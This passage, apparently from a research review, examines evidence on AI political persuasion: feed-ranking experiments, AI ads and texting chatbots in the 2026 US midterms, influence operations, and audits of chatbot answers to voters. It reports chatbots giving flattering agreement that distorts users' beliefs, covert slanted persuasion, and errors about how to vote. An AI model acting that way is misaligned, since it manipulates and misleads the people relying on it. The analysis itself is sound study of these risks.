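In the second experiment, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either X's ranked feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions. They became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and their views of the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine also shifted. Their stated party affiliation did not change.

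Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this is because X's ranking had shown users more posts from conservative activists, and some users followed those accounts and kept seeing their posts after returning to a chronological feed.

This is one possible explanation for the 2020 results. Guess and colleagues switched the ranking off for people who had already used it for years. If its influence persists through the accounts people follow and the opinions they have formed, removing it for three months would change little, even if it had affected them considerably at the start. Other explanations are possible, because X in 2023 and Facebook in 2020 differed in their users, their ranking and the news of the day. Meta had also temporarily changed its ranking around the 2020 election to limit misinformation, so the feed used for comparison differed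 somewhat from Facebook's normal one.

Hostility between the parties changed in ten days in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, but did not change significantly in seven weeks in Gauthier's. The results may differ because Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, whereas Gauthier's experiment tested X's own ranking, which changed many things at once, most of them unrelated to hostility. A ranking designed to change one attitude should change it more than one designed to keep people on the site.

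In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), consenting users received either their platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives, four designed to reduce polarisation and one to improve knowledge of the news. The researchers specified ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. Polarisation fell, and positive experiences on the platform and active time also changed. If the ten outcomes were independent and the rankings had no real effects, three or more would pass the usual test of significance only about 1% of the time.

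Someone could use the same methods to increase hostility or promote a policy. Unlike a chatbot that argues openly, a ranking can reach people without their having to start a conversation.

### Effect per exposure and amount of exposure

Total influence depends on how strongly each exposure affects a person and how many exposures there are, as Chen and colleagues recognised when they separated receiving a message from accepting it. A conversation with a chatbot has a large effect on the person having it, but few people have one about a given policy. People see dozens or hundreds of posts a day in a feed, though each post presumably has a tiny effect.

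Early figures from American campaigns suggest that few voters choose to talk with a campaign's AI. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), one firm reports that more than 3 million AI-written texts led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied to its chatbots. Some of these texts were meant to find out what voters thought, so even fewer conversations would have involved an attempt to persuade.

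At those rates, covert persuasion could have the larger total effect even though it is far weaker. If 1.2% of people accept an overt conversation and 21% of them change their answer on a policy, about 0.25% of everyone who received the offer will have changed their answer. Kalla's covert chatbot changed about 1% among all its users, without having to ask anyone. Overt persuasion would have the larger effect only if the acceptance rate rose above a threshold of 5% to 9%, depending on which of Kalla's two measures one uses.

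The comparison is rough, since the covert effect is uncertain and the texting figures come from a firm that sells the service. It also assumes that the covert persuader already controls an assistant people use every day, which is true of an AI company but not of a campaign. Kalla's result is therefore more reassuring about campaigns that offer chatbots to voters than about AI companies that could slant their own chatbots.

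The cost of getting attention also reduces the advantage that AI gives to campaigns. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, at $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 with traditional methods. AI makes the argument itself almost free, but it reduces the total cost per persuaded voter by only about a quarter to a half.

Exposure to AI persuasion could rise without any campaign paying for it. CITP Blog cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question, and 65% reported seeing AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. People who search for a ballot measure can see a summary without first being invited to a conversation with an AI. A slanted summary might persuade each reader much less than a conversation would, but it would reach them just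 when they wanted to know about the measure.

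## Elections and influence campaigns

Campaigns and governments have used AI to produce far more political material since 2024, but nobody has shown that this material changed many votes. The best-documented case is the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which the Democrats won easily, as many polls had predicted. Campaigns mostly used AI to make advertisements. A few had chatbots exchange text messages with voters, which is much closer to what researchers have tested in experiments.

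### AI-generated ads in the midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 election cycle. Its count for 2026 grew quickly:

| Date of the count | Ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | At least $80 million |
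| 11 October | 220 | $137 million |
| Last weekend before the vote | Close to 300 | Over $187 million |

The true totals are higher because campaigns often don't disclose that they used AI, as the project's co-director Erika Franklin Fowler explains in WSHU's *A Connecticut report shows uptick in AI campaign ads nationally* (2026). Only 27% of the ads found by 11 October carried a notice about AI, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

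NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Michigan, a fake video showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, another showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* points out that these results don't show whether the ads failed to sway voters or just swayed too few of them.

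Strategists from both parties told NHPR that the ads had achieved little. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, thought many were too absurd to work and that voters connect better with true stories told by real people. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, found none memorable but considered them useful for reinforcing a message, such as by showing an opponent dancing with someone unpopular. Researchers at New York University think such ads are better at mobilising supporters and raising money than at changing anyone's choice of candidate, according to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026). Travis Ridout, Fowler's co-director, warns in UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026) that people may recognise a video as fake and still be influenced by its false claim. These are informed opinions, but nobody quoted here had measured the ads' effect on votes.

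The ads are also weak evidence about AI persuasion in general. AI produced the pictures, but the ads were still short and couldn't respond to the viewer. Sponsors spent the $187 million on promoting the ads, and would probably have spent much of it on conventional ads otherwise. The effect of an AI-generated ad should therefore be compared with that of the conventional ad it replaced. Even if it worked no better, it could help a campaign because it is cheaper to make. An ad maker quoted by IBTimes UK said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

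### Chatbots that text voters

Firms that run AI canvassing load a chatbot with material the campaign has approved, such as speeches and press releases, and have it text voters and converse with anyone who replies. CBS News describes two of these firms. Convos.ai scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (eager to work for the campaign), so that staff know whom to contact again. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, trains its chatbots in deep canvassing and has another AI check each reply for errors. Campaigns can read the full conversations. Most states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI.

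Deep canvassing may not be the most effective method Vector could have chosen, since it worked less well than an instruction to use facts in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments. Limiting a chatbot to approved material should reduce false claims, but may also give it fewer facts to offer. However, Vector's partner Marty Santalucia says that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, while the typical conversation in the American election experiment lasted about six minutes.

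Some campaigns use the chatbots mainly to learn voters' views. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, used the scores to find people who strongly disagreed with him and phoned them himself. The chatbot would have helped him win any votes he gained this way, but experiments on chatbot persuasion would not count them. He also phoned everyone who had objected to the use of AI.

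### How many votes the conversations could change

Vector says it sent more than 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. In the American election experiment, about one person in 25 said they would switch to the chatbot's candidate. If Vector's chatbots were equally persuasive,

35,000 ÷ 25 = 1,400 people would switch, or about 0.05% of those texted.

This treats each text as going to a different person. If Vector texted people several times, the 1,400 votes would be a larger share of the people it texted, but the total would not change. Parsi's campaign sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations, which on the same assumption would have won him 16 votes.

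The estimate is probably too generous. The one in 25 refers to people who had not already planned to vote for the chatbot's candidate, while some of those who answer a campaign's text already support it. Participants also stated their intentions straight after the conversation, and only about a third of the shift in support remained a month later. Many of Vector's conversations may have been brief, or not attempts to persuade at all. Other assumptions would raise the total:

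| Assumption | People who switch | Share of those texted |
|---|---|---|
| One in 25 of everyone who has a conversation | 1,400 | 0.05% |
| The same, but half of them already supported the candidate | 700 | 0.02% |
| The same, and a third of the effect lasts until polling day | About 230 | 0.008% |
| One in 10 switches, as in Canada and Poland | 3,500 | 0.12% |
| One in 25 switches, but ten times as many people reply | 14,000 | 0.47% |

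The reply rate is the hardest of these to improve, since it depends on how voters want to spend their time. Campaigns could more easily hold the conversations shortly before the vote, or use them for ballot measures and little-known candidates.

Small numbers can still matter in a close race. If all 1,400 people lived in one congressional district where 300,000 people voted, the gap between the candidates would change by 2,800 votes, or 0.9 percentage points. But a campaign would have had to send ten texts for every voter in the district to get that result.

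### What it costs to persuade a voter

Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the estimates published by Chen and colleagues as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. The calculation is simple:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of people reached who change their mind

To estimate the cost of reaching people with a chatbot, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to it. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, so each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents of computing. They assumed that 5% of people would change their minds and still hold the new view a month later, as in their survey experiment, which put the cost at about $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people a dollar to take part reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through the survey platform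 Prolific reduced it to $48.

The cost estimate for traditional methods is based on YouTube ads that viewers can't skip, which campaign professionals said cost about five cents per showing in 2024. If an ad persuades 0.05% of the people who see it, as the estimate assumes, that comes to $100 per persuaded voter.

The 0.05% comes from a very pessimistic assumption. A video had also changed about 5% of minds in the survey experiment, but people at home pay less attention than people in a study. The researchers therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive in real life. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and the researchers used the 1%. For the chatbot, they assumed that the whole effect would survive. They describe the calculation as a bounding exercise and acknowledge that it may overstate what chatbots can do. Other assumptions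 reverse the result:

| Share of the survey effect that survives outside the study | Cost per voter, YouTube ad | Cost per voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for the ad, 100% for the chatbot | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for the ad, 100% for the chatbot | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $340 to $530 |

The chatbots in the experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are more persuasive. But even a model that persuaded twice as many people would cost more than three times as much per voter persuaded as the ad in the middle row. The claim that AI persuasion is already cheaper than advertising therefore has little support.

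Ads also scale better, because viewers don't have to agree to a conversation. A month of unskippable YouTube ads could reach 42 million people, which would change 21,000 votes on the pessimistic assumption and 294,000 on the median one. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad offering a dollar, and 73 of them (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would change about 57,000 votes, more than the pessimistic YouTube estimate but far less than the median one. Both chatbot estimates assume that the chatbot keeps its full effect. The Meta ad also came from a university, which probably attracted more people than a political campaign would.

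### Foreign influence operations

Foreign governments face the same problem of getting attention, and usually also have to hide who they are. Generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of their campaigns, according to *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), but it is still unclear whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Researchers know a fair amount about what the operations publish and less about how many real people see it, and they have almost no evidence on whether it changes anyone's mind.

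The threat intelligence firm Alethea reported that Doppelgänger, a long-running operation backed by the Russian state, targeted the American, Israeli and upcoming French elections at the same time in early October 2026. It used more than 50 fake accounts and more than 150,000 posts on X, with over 1,000 automated accounts to boost them.

Other campaigns publish little. In early October, OpenAI reported that a covert campaign linked to Iran had published about 100 articles under invented writers' names since July 2025. That is fewer than two a week, which one person could have written without AI. Most were about relations between the United States and Iran, and the articles became more frequent after the two countries went to war in February, so influencing the midterms may not have been the campaign's main purpose.

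There are also signs that unidentified operators are producing more AI-written content. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) presents a method that looks for AI-written messages and then checks whether they cluster by time, user and topic. The method recovered clear patterns from test campaigns made with GPT-written messages. In posts about the 2024 American election, it found increasing amounts of AI-generated text and coordinated activity. These findings don't show how many people read the posts or what they thought of them.

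Analysts who have looked at the reach of influence campaigns have mostly found little. The network analysis firm Graphika studied three China-linked groups of accounts active on X before the midterms and found that most of the attention they received came from accounts in their own circles. CNA reports that American intelligence agencies found attempts by Russia, Iran and others to influence voters, but that these appeared minimal overall and did not surge around election day as expected.

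OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in 2024, covered five of them. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Tadepalli notes that many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Low reach limits an operation's direct effect, however persuasive its posts are. Reach can grow suddenly if a politician or celebrity repeats the material. Saifuddin Ahmed, who co-wrote the analysis of the Reddit experiment, told CNA that most small operations fail at the first step, reaching people, but can have more impact when trusted public figures share their content.

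### Tadepalli's case that AI persuasion is missing

In a November 2026 essay, Tadepalli uses this record to argue that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments does not carry over to politics. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so he reasons that if AI out-persuaded the best humans wherever it was used, the results should be visible by now. Instead, AI ads did little for the Republicans, few voters answered the chatbots, and influence operations struggled to find an audience. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against limits on Nvidia's chip sales to China, but Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

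His explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy, because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. He limits the argument to AI that communicates information and opinions directly, which excludes AI that controls what a platform recommends. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, published shortly afterwards, covert persuasion had little effect, which fits the argument.

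The evidence is stronger on attention than on persuasion. Parsi's 1.7% reply rate shows that few voters wanted to talk, but it doesn't measure the effect on those who did. Vector's figure for hour-long conversations suggests that the few who do talk are quite engaged, since an hour is a long time to spend on a political text message. Tadepalli instead takes the two figures as a sign of weakness, and treats them as results from one campaign.

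His argument from the polls is weaker. He reasons that effective AI messages would have produced a late swing that polls partly missed, so Republicans, who bought most of the AI ads, should have outperformed their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls would already have reflected any votes that AI ads changed before the last surveys, and they also miss for other reasons, such as wrong guesses about who will vote. If advertising usually moves vote choice by less than one percentage point, a four-point polling error could easily hide its effect.

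Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, weighs the same conflict and places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. This is lower than the experiments suggest because Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact. Linch also counts the ability to capture attention and build relationships as part of persuasion, so a chatbot can be excellent at changing the minds of people who are already listening and still be a mediocre persuader overall. Much of the difference between the experimental results and the sceptics' view comes from this choice of definition.

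### Undetected operations, slow adoption and lost trust

One reply is that successful operations go unnoticed. Analysts can only report what they catch, and they probably catch the clumsiest operators most often. Political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms may come to light much later, partly because their targets have an incentive to keep quiet. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* had predicted that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not become known until 2027 or later. Fewer people may also be looking. The American government scaled back its election protection teams in 2025, and Meta and other social media companies have cut their safety teams. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up special units for the election.

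Detecting an influence campaign can depend heavily on luck. In Italy in November 2026, fake accounts commenting under politicians' posts gave themselves away by publishing an AI model's refusals to write the comments. The campaign was apparently meant to support a petition to hold imported farm products to European animal welfare standards. The cybersecurity expert Alessandro Orlowski told Adnkronos, in *Social, bot fuori uso sotto i post dei politici*, that the operators had probably been relying on an old model which the developer replaced with a stricter one. Some of the accounts had posted other comments without this problem. Nobody has shown that the organisations behind the petition ran the accounts, or that the comments persuaded anyone.

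Small operations could more plausibly go undetected than large ones. A few dozen accounts in a local group could easily escape notice, as the Zurich researchers' accounts did on Reddit for months. An operation that shifted millions of votes would need to reach many millions of people, and would be much harder to hide. If someone treats every failure to find large effects as proof of how well they are hidden, no evidence could count against the claim that they exist.

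Campaigns may also have been slow to adopt the technology. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns still seem to be experimenting with AI canvassing. Steinhauser expects AI ads to be indistinguishable from conventional ones by 2028, and he expects consultants to target them at individuals using data collected this year. If he is right, the ads would no longer put people off by looking fake. The case for individual targeting is weaker, since using personal information increased persuasion by less than a point in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Slow adoption explains only part of the shortfall in canvassing, because the campaigns that did use chatbots got few replies.

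The remaining reply is that election results miss the greater danger, which Ahmed told CNA is a slow loss of trust in institutions. Once people know that any video might be fake, they can dismiss real evidence as made up. NHPR reported a survey in which 61% of Americans, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats, were concerned that misleading AI-generated audio or video had affected the midterms. But people can worry about fakes without losing trust, and the worry could even make them check more carefully. To establish harm, researchers would need to follow the same people over several years and test whether those who see more fakes come to doubt genuine reports more often. Such a finding would not contradict Tadepalli, who claims only that AI is not persuading people.

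### Why an election result cannot settle the matter

Nobody can rerun an election without AI to measure its effect. Republicans bought most of the AI ads and lost, but they might have lost by more without them. In the Texas Republican primary, an AI ad supporting Ken Paxton showed his rival, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and Paxton won. He then released more AI ads and lost to Talarico in November. Comparing Paxton's two results doesn't show what the ads did, because the candidates, the voters and the national mood also differed.

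Even a field experiment would struggle if it compared everyone a campaign texted with everyone it didn't. Suppose the true effect is the 0.05% estimated above, in a race where about half of people vote for each side. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 16 million people in each group:

people per group = 2 × 0.5² × (2.8 / 0.0005)² ≈ 16 million

Here 0.5 is the standard deviation of a vote for or against a candidate, 0.0005 is the effect, and 2.8 is the usual multiplier for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

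A better design would compare only people who reply. A campaign could randomly assign half of them to the persuasive chatbot and half to a chatbot that talks about something else, then ask everyone shortly after the election how they voted. If one in 25 switches, the effect among these people is 0.04, and about 2,450 people in each group would be enough to detect it. Vector had seven times as many conversations as that would require. Its clients would have to give up some chances to persuade voters, and because ballots are secret, the results would depend on people reporting their votes honestly.

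## Records of chatbot use and single cases

In records of ordinary chatbot use, severe distortion of people's beliefs or choices is rare, and most of it begins when a chatbot agrees with something the user already thought. A substantial minority of voters now ask chatbots about politics. Audits have found many errors in the answers, though the number varies between audits. A few well-documented cases are much more alarming, but they don't show how common such cases are.

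### A million and a half conversations with Claude

The main study of ordinary use comes from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of harm, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

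- **Distorted beliefs:** The chatbot convinces her that the forest is worthless scrubland.
- **Distorted values:** She knows the facts, but the chatbot pressures her into putting economic needs above nature when she doesn't really rank them that way.
- **Distorted actions:** She knows the facts and her own values, but has the chatbot write her public comment, which doesn't express her view.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could cause these harms. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For harm to beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, while confirming a delusion or inventing information counted as severe. Claude Opus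 4.5 also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

| What the conversation could distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Values | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Moderate cases were more common than severe ones. Sharma and colleagues examined 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, 7,883 with that potential for values and 13,172 for actions. If those were all the cases in the sample, they made up about 0.5% of conversations for beliefs, 0.5% for values and 0.9% for actions.

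The averages are low partly because people use Claude so much for programming. Software development accounted for about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the harms. The share was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% for both health and "society and culture". A chatbot that people used mainly for company or personal advice could therefore have a much higher overall rate. Even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day if people had 100 million in total.

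When a conversation risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common cause was flattering agreement, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Claude rarely invented facts. Typically, a user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it, so the distortion often grew during the conversation.

### Users liked the risky conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, values or actions. Conversations in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief also received a larger share than average. The share was well below average only where people seemed to have judged or acted against their own values, and many of those people had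 expressed regret.

This comparison is some of the best evidence from real users that training on approval can reward manipulation. Users who regret a chatbot's advice can give it a low rating, but those who still hold a false belief it encouraged don't know it misled them. The comparison wasn't an experiment, so nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

The researchers then tested a model of the kind that scores replies during Claude's training. They had Claude respond 32 times to each of 360 prompts written to tempt it into harmful replies. Picking the highest-scoring replies made little difference to the share that were harmful, so in this test the scoring model neither reproduced the users' preference nor corrected for it.

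In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This was partly because people discussed risky subjects more, but the rate also rose within those subjects. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

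### What a log graded by a model can show

Logs have a big advantage over experiments because nobody recruited the users or chose their topics. They are good for finding which problems occur and in which subjects those problems are most concentrated, but less reliable for exact rates.

Even a very accurate classifier can produce many false alarms when it looks for something rare. The 0.076% figure represents about 1,140 conversations. If the classifier wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false alarms. In the validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have often confused moderate cases with severe ones. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases, which would lower the count.

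The grader was also a Claude model, like the models whose conversations it graded. If they share a political slant, the grader may see a slanted answer as accurate. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who later regretted a decision and never told Claude. The figures for actual harm are therefore probably closer to a minimum, although false alarms could inflate them.

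Much of what the study counts isn't manipulation in the usual sense. A chatbot that agrees too readily may have no hidden aim, and someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may only want help with the wording.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, and about a quarter used them every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Only 11% of adults rely on them for news, up from 6% in 2024, and the share who use AI search results rose from 7% to 15%, according to *State of the facts 2026* (2026) by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

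Estimates of how many people use chatbots for political information depend heavily on the question asked. In April 2026, 56% of the 1,000 adults in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) said they never used chatbots for information about politics, so up to 44% sometimes did. A month later, only 15% of the registered voters in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) planned to seek political information from a chatbot. Young voters and voters of color were the most likely to do so.

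Suppose 15% of voters used a chatbot that leaned one way, and it moved their support by 3.7 points, as GPT-4o did in the voice experiment on feminism when it had no assigned position. If support were spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 0.6% of votes would change, which could decide a very close referendum. This estimate is probably too high for most uses, because reading an answer takes much less time than a ten-minute conversation, and different chatbots may lean in different directions.

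In Verasight's survey, 63% of people were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, including 38% who were completely uncomfortable. ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information* reported that in 2024 about two-thirds of Americans had little or no confidence that AI tools gave reliable, factual information. The two surveys' questions differ too much to show whether trust has changed. People who use chatbots may trust them more than most people do. In a poll reported by Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and elections, checking facts (43%) and summarising news or political topics (44%) were among the main reasons given by voters who had used AI for political information or might do so.

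People often use chatbots for races that get little news coverage. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He gave it his principles, and it compared the candidates against them. When it found little about one Democrat's views on immigration, it did not assume that she held the usual Democratic position. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects people's experience of the world, warned that a chatbot might still select facts that reinforce the way someone already leans, making them more confident without necessarily teaching them more.

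The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 general election. In a test, people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. Chatbots can thus inform people despite their errors, though an average gain in knowledge could hide a slant on one issue.

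### Disliking AI campaigners without refusing to talk to them

People may judge AI differently when a campaign uses it to contact them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to contact people like them. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact would be a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it would aim to inform or to persuade. The table shows the average change in ratings on a seven-point scale.

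| Rating | AI instead of a human: US | AI instead of a human: UK | Persuading instead of informing: US | Persuading instead of informing: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Threat to one's freedom of opinion | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
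| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

People objected to being persuaded mainly because it threatened their freedom to make up their own minds. They seem to object to AI more because they see a machine as the wrong messenger. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected persuasion by AI to provoke an especially strong reaction, but it didn't. In Britain, using AI made less difference on several measures when the campaign was already trying to persuade.

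Most surprisingly, AI didn't make people less willing to take part. The margins of error rule out a drop of more than about a fifth of a point in either country. British participants who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to AI in this respect than the other British participants did, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward.

However, stated willingness is a poor guide to behaviour. It averaged 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in Britain, just below the middle of the scale, yet only 1% to 2% of voters replied to campaigns' AI texts in the midterms. The experiment is better evidence about reputation. Association with AI outreach worsened people's view of an organisation by about 0.4 SD in both countries. At Vector Political's reply rate, a campaign contacts about 80 people for each one who talks to its chatbot, so it could annoy many voters for every conversation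 it gains. But participants judged a description of a campaign they disagreed with, and they knew it would use AI, whereas real voters often don't know when a campaign is using it.

### What chatbots tell voters

Two audits of chatbots before the US midterms produced very different error rates. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). In October, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit and found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers, or 10.9% if misleading claims are included, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can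 mislead voters* (2026).

The audits used different questions and tested different systems, and counting any error is stricter than counting only clear ones, so the gap doesn't mean that chatbots improved sevenfold in five months. Forum AI's 90% failure rate for election answers combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so an accurate answer could fail because of a single source.

Mistakes about how to vote may matter more than mistakes about candidates, because they can stop someone from voting. Dewey Square found that 13.9% of answers about voting procedures were inaccurate or out of date, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude, for example, gave Michigan registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Such errors could change a result without persuading anybody, but only if they affected one side's voters more than the other's.

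In Dewey Square's test, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions about a third of the time and ChatGPT about a tenth. Anthropic objected that Dewey Square ran part of the test through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Dewey Square's client, Innovating for the Public Good, replied that its own comparison with the ordinary website produced similar results. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. CITP Blog argues that systems behave quite differently through such interfaces, so its researchers used people's own ChatGPT accounts.

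That audit also found that answers vary a lot by chance. When users asked twice about local election news with the same ChatGPT memory setting, the two answers differed in slant by at least one point on the seven-point scale 24% of the time. When memory was on for one answer and off for the other, they differed that much 38% of the time. Two neighbours could therefore get noticeably different accounts of the same rally without knowing it.

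The audits' findings conflict less on the direction of the slant, because they measured different things. In Forum AI's test, biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. CITP Blog measured only how ChatGPT's memory changed its answers, and reported a small shift towards the user's own party. An assistant could therefore lean left overall, but less so for Republicans.

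Slant can also enter an answer through its sources. When Dewey Square asked about opponents' attacks on a candidate, the chatbots generally cited less trustworthy websites. When it asked who was winning, all of them commonly cited betting markets, which traders can manipulate. In Forum AI's test, 35% of answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. An answer can cite an outlet without repeating its propaganda, but few readers check whether it does.

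Chatbots usually refuse to tell people how to vote, but some suggest candidates when pressed slightly. NPR's reporters posed as three New York voters with different politics, and all five chatbots they tested declined to recommend candidates at first. After two or three prompts, including one saying the voter was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's stated views. In CITP Blog's audit, which applied no such pressure, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate.

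A list that matches a voter's stated views may serve them well. Tactical advice is riskier because it depends on predictions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude advised a liberal voter in Los Angeles, who wanted to stop a Republican candidate for mayor, to vote for the incumbent rather than a city council member. Both advanced and the Republican lost, so in hindsight she could have chosen either. If an assistant gave the same tactical advice to every voter in her position, it could help decide which candidate advanced.

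### Content written for chatbots to repeat

Political campaigns have begun to write material for chatbots as well as for people, a practice called generative engine optimisation. A chatbot that searches the web can only repeat what it finds there. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, which researches elections and democracy, told NPR that an answer about a candidate may simply reflect who worked hardest to get their material into it.

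Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that supports progressive candidates, believes candidates have "an immense amount of control" over chatbots' answers about them. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), he describes a candidate for the board of a transport authority near Denver. Chatbots didn't recognise the office, so he created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections. Haines also found that chatbots rarely use paywalled articles and cite local news more often than national news, according to WTOP News' *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). That would favour anyone who can publish free pages that look like local news.

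A test in the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey suggests that candidates have difficulty controlling what AI search says about them. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* scored candidates' websites on how well AI search could use them. Republican Jack Ciattarelli's site scored 74, and Democrat Mikie Sherrill's scored 66. Yet when the testers asked Google's AI about Ciattarelli's healthcare plans, it cited none of his pages, and its sources included two organisations that had endorsed Sherrill. In answers about Sherrill, about half the citations were to her own material, mostly her official congressional website.

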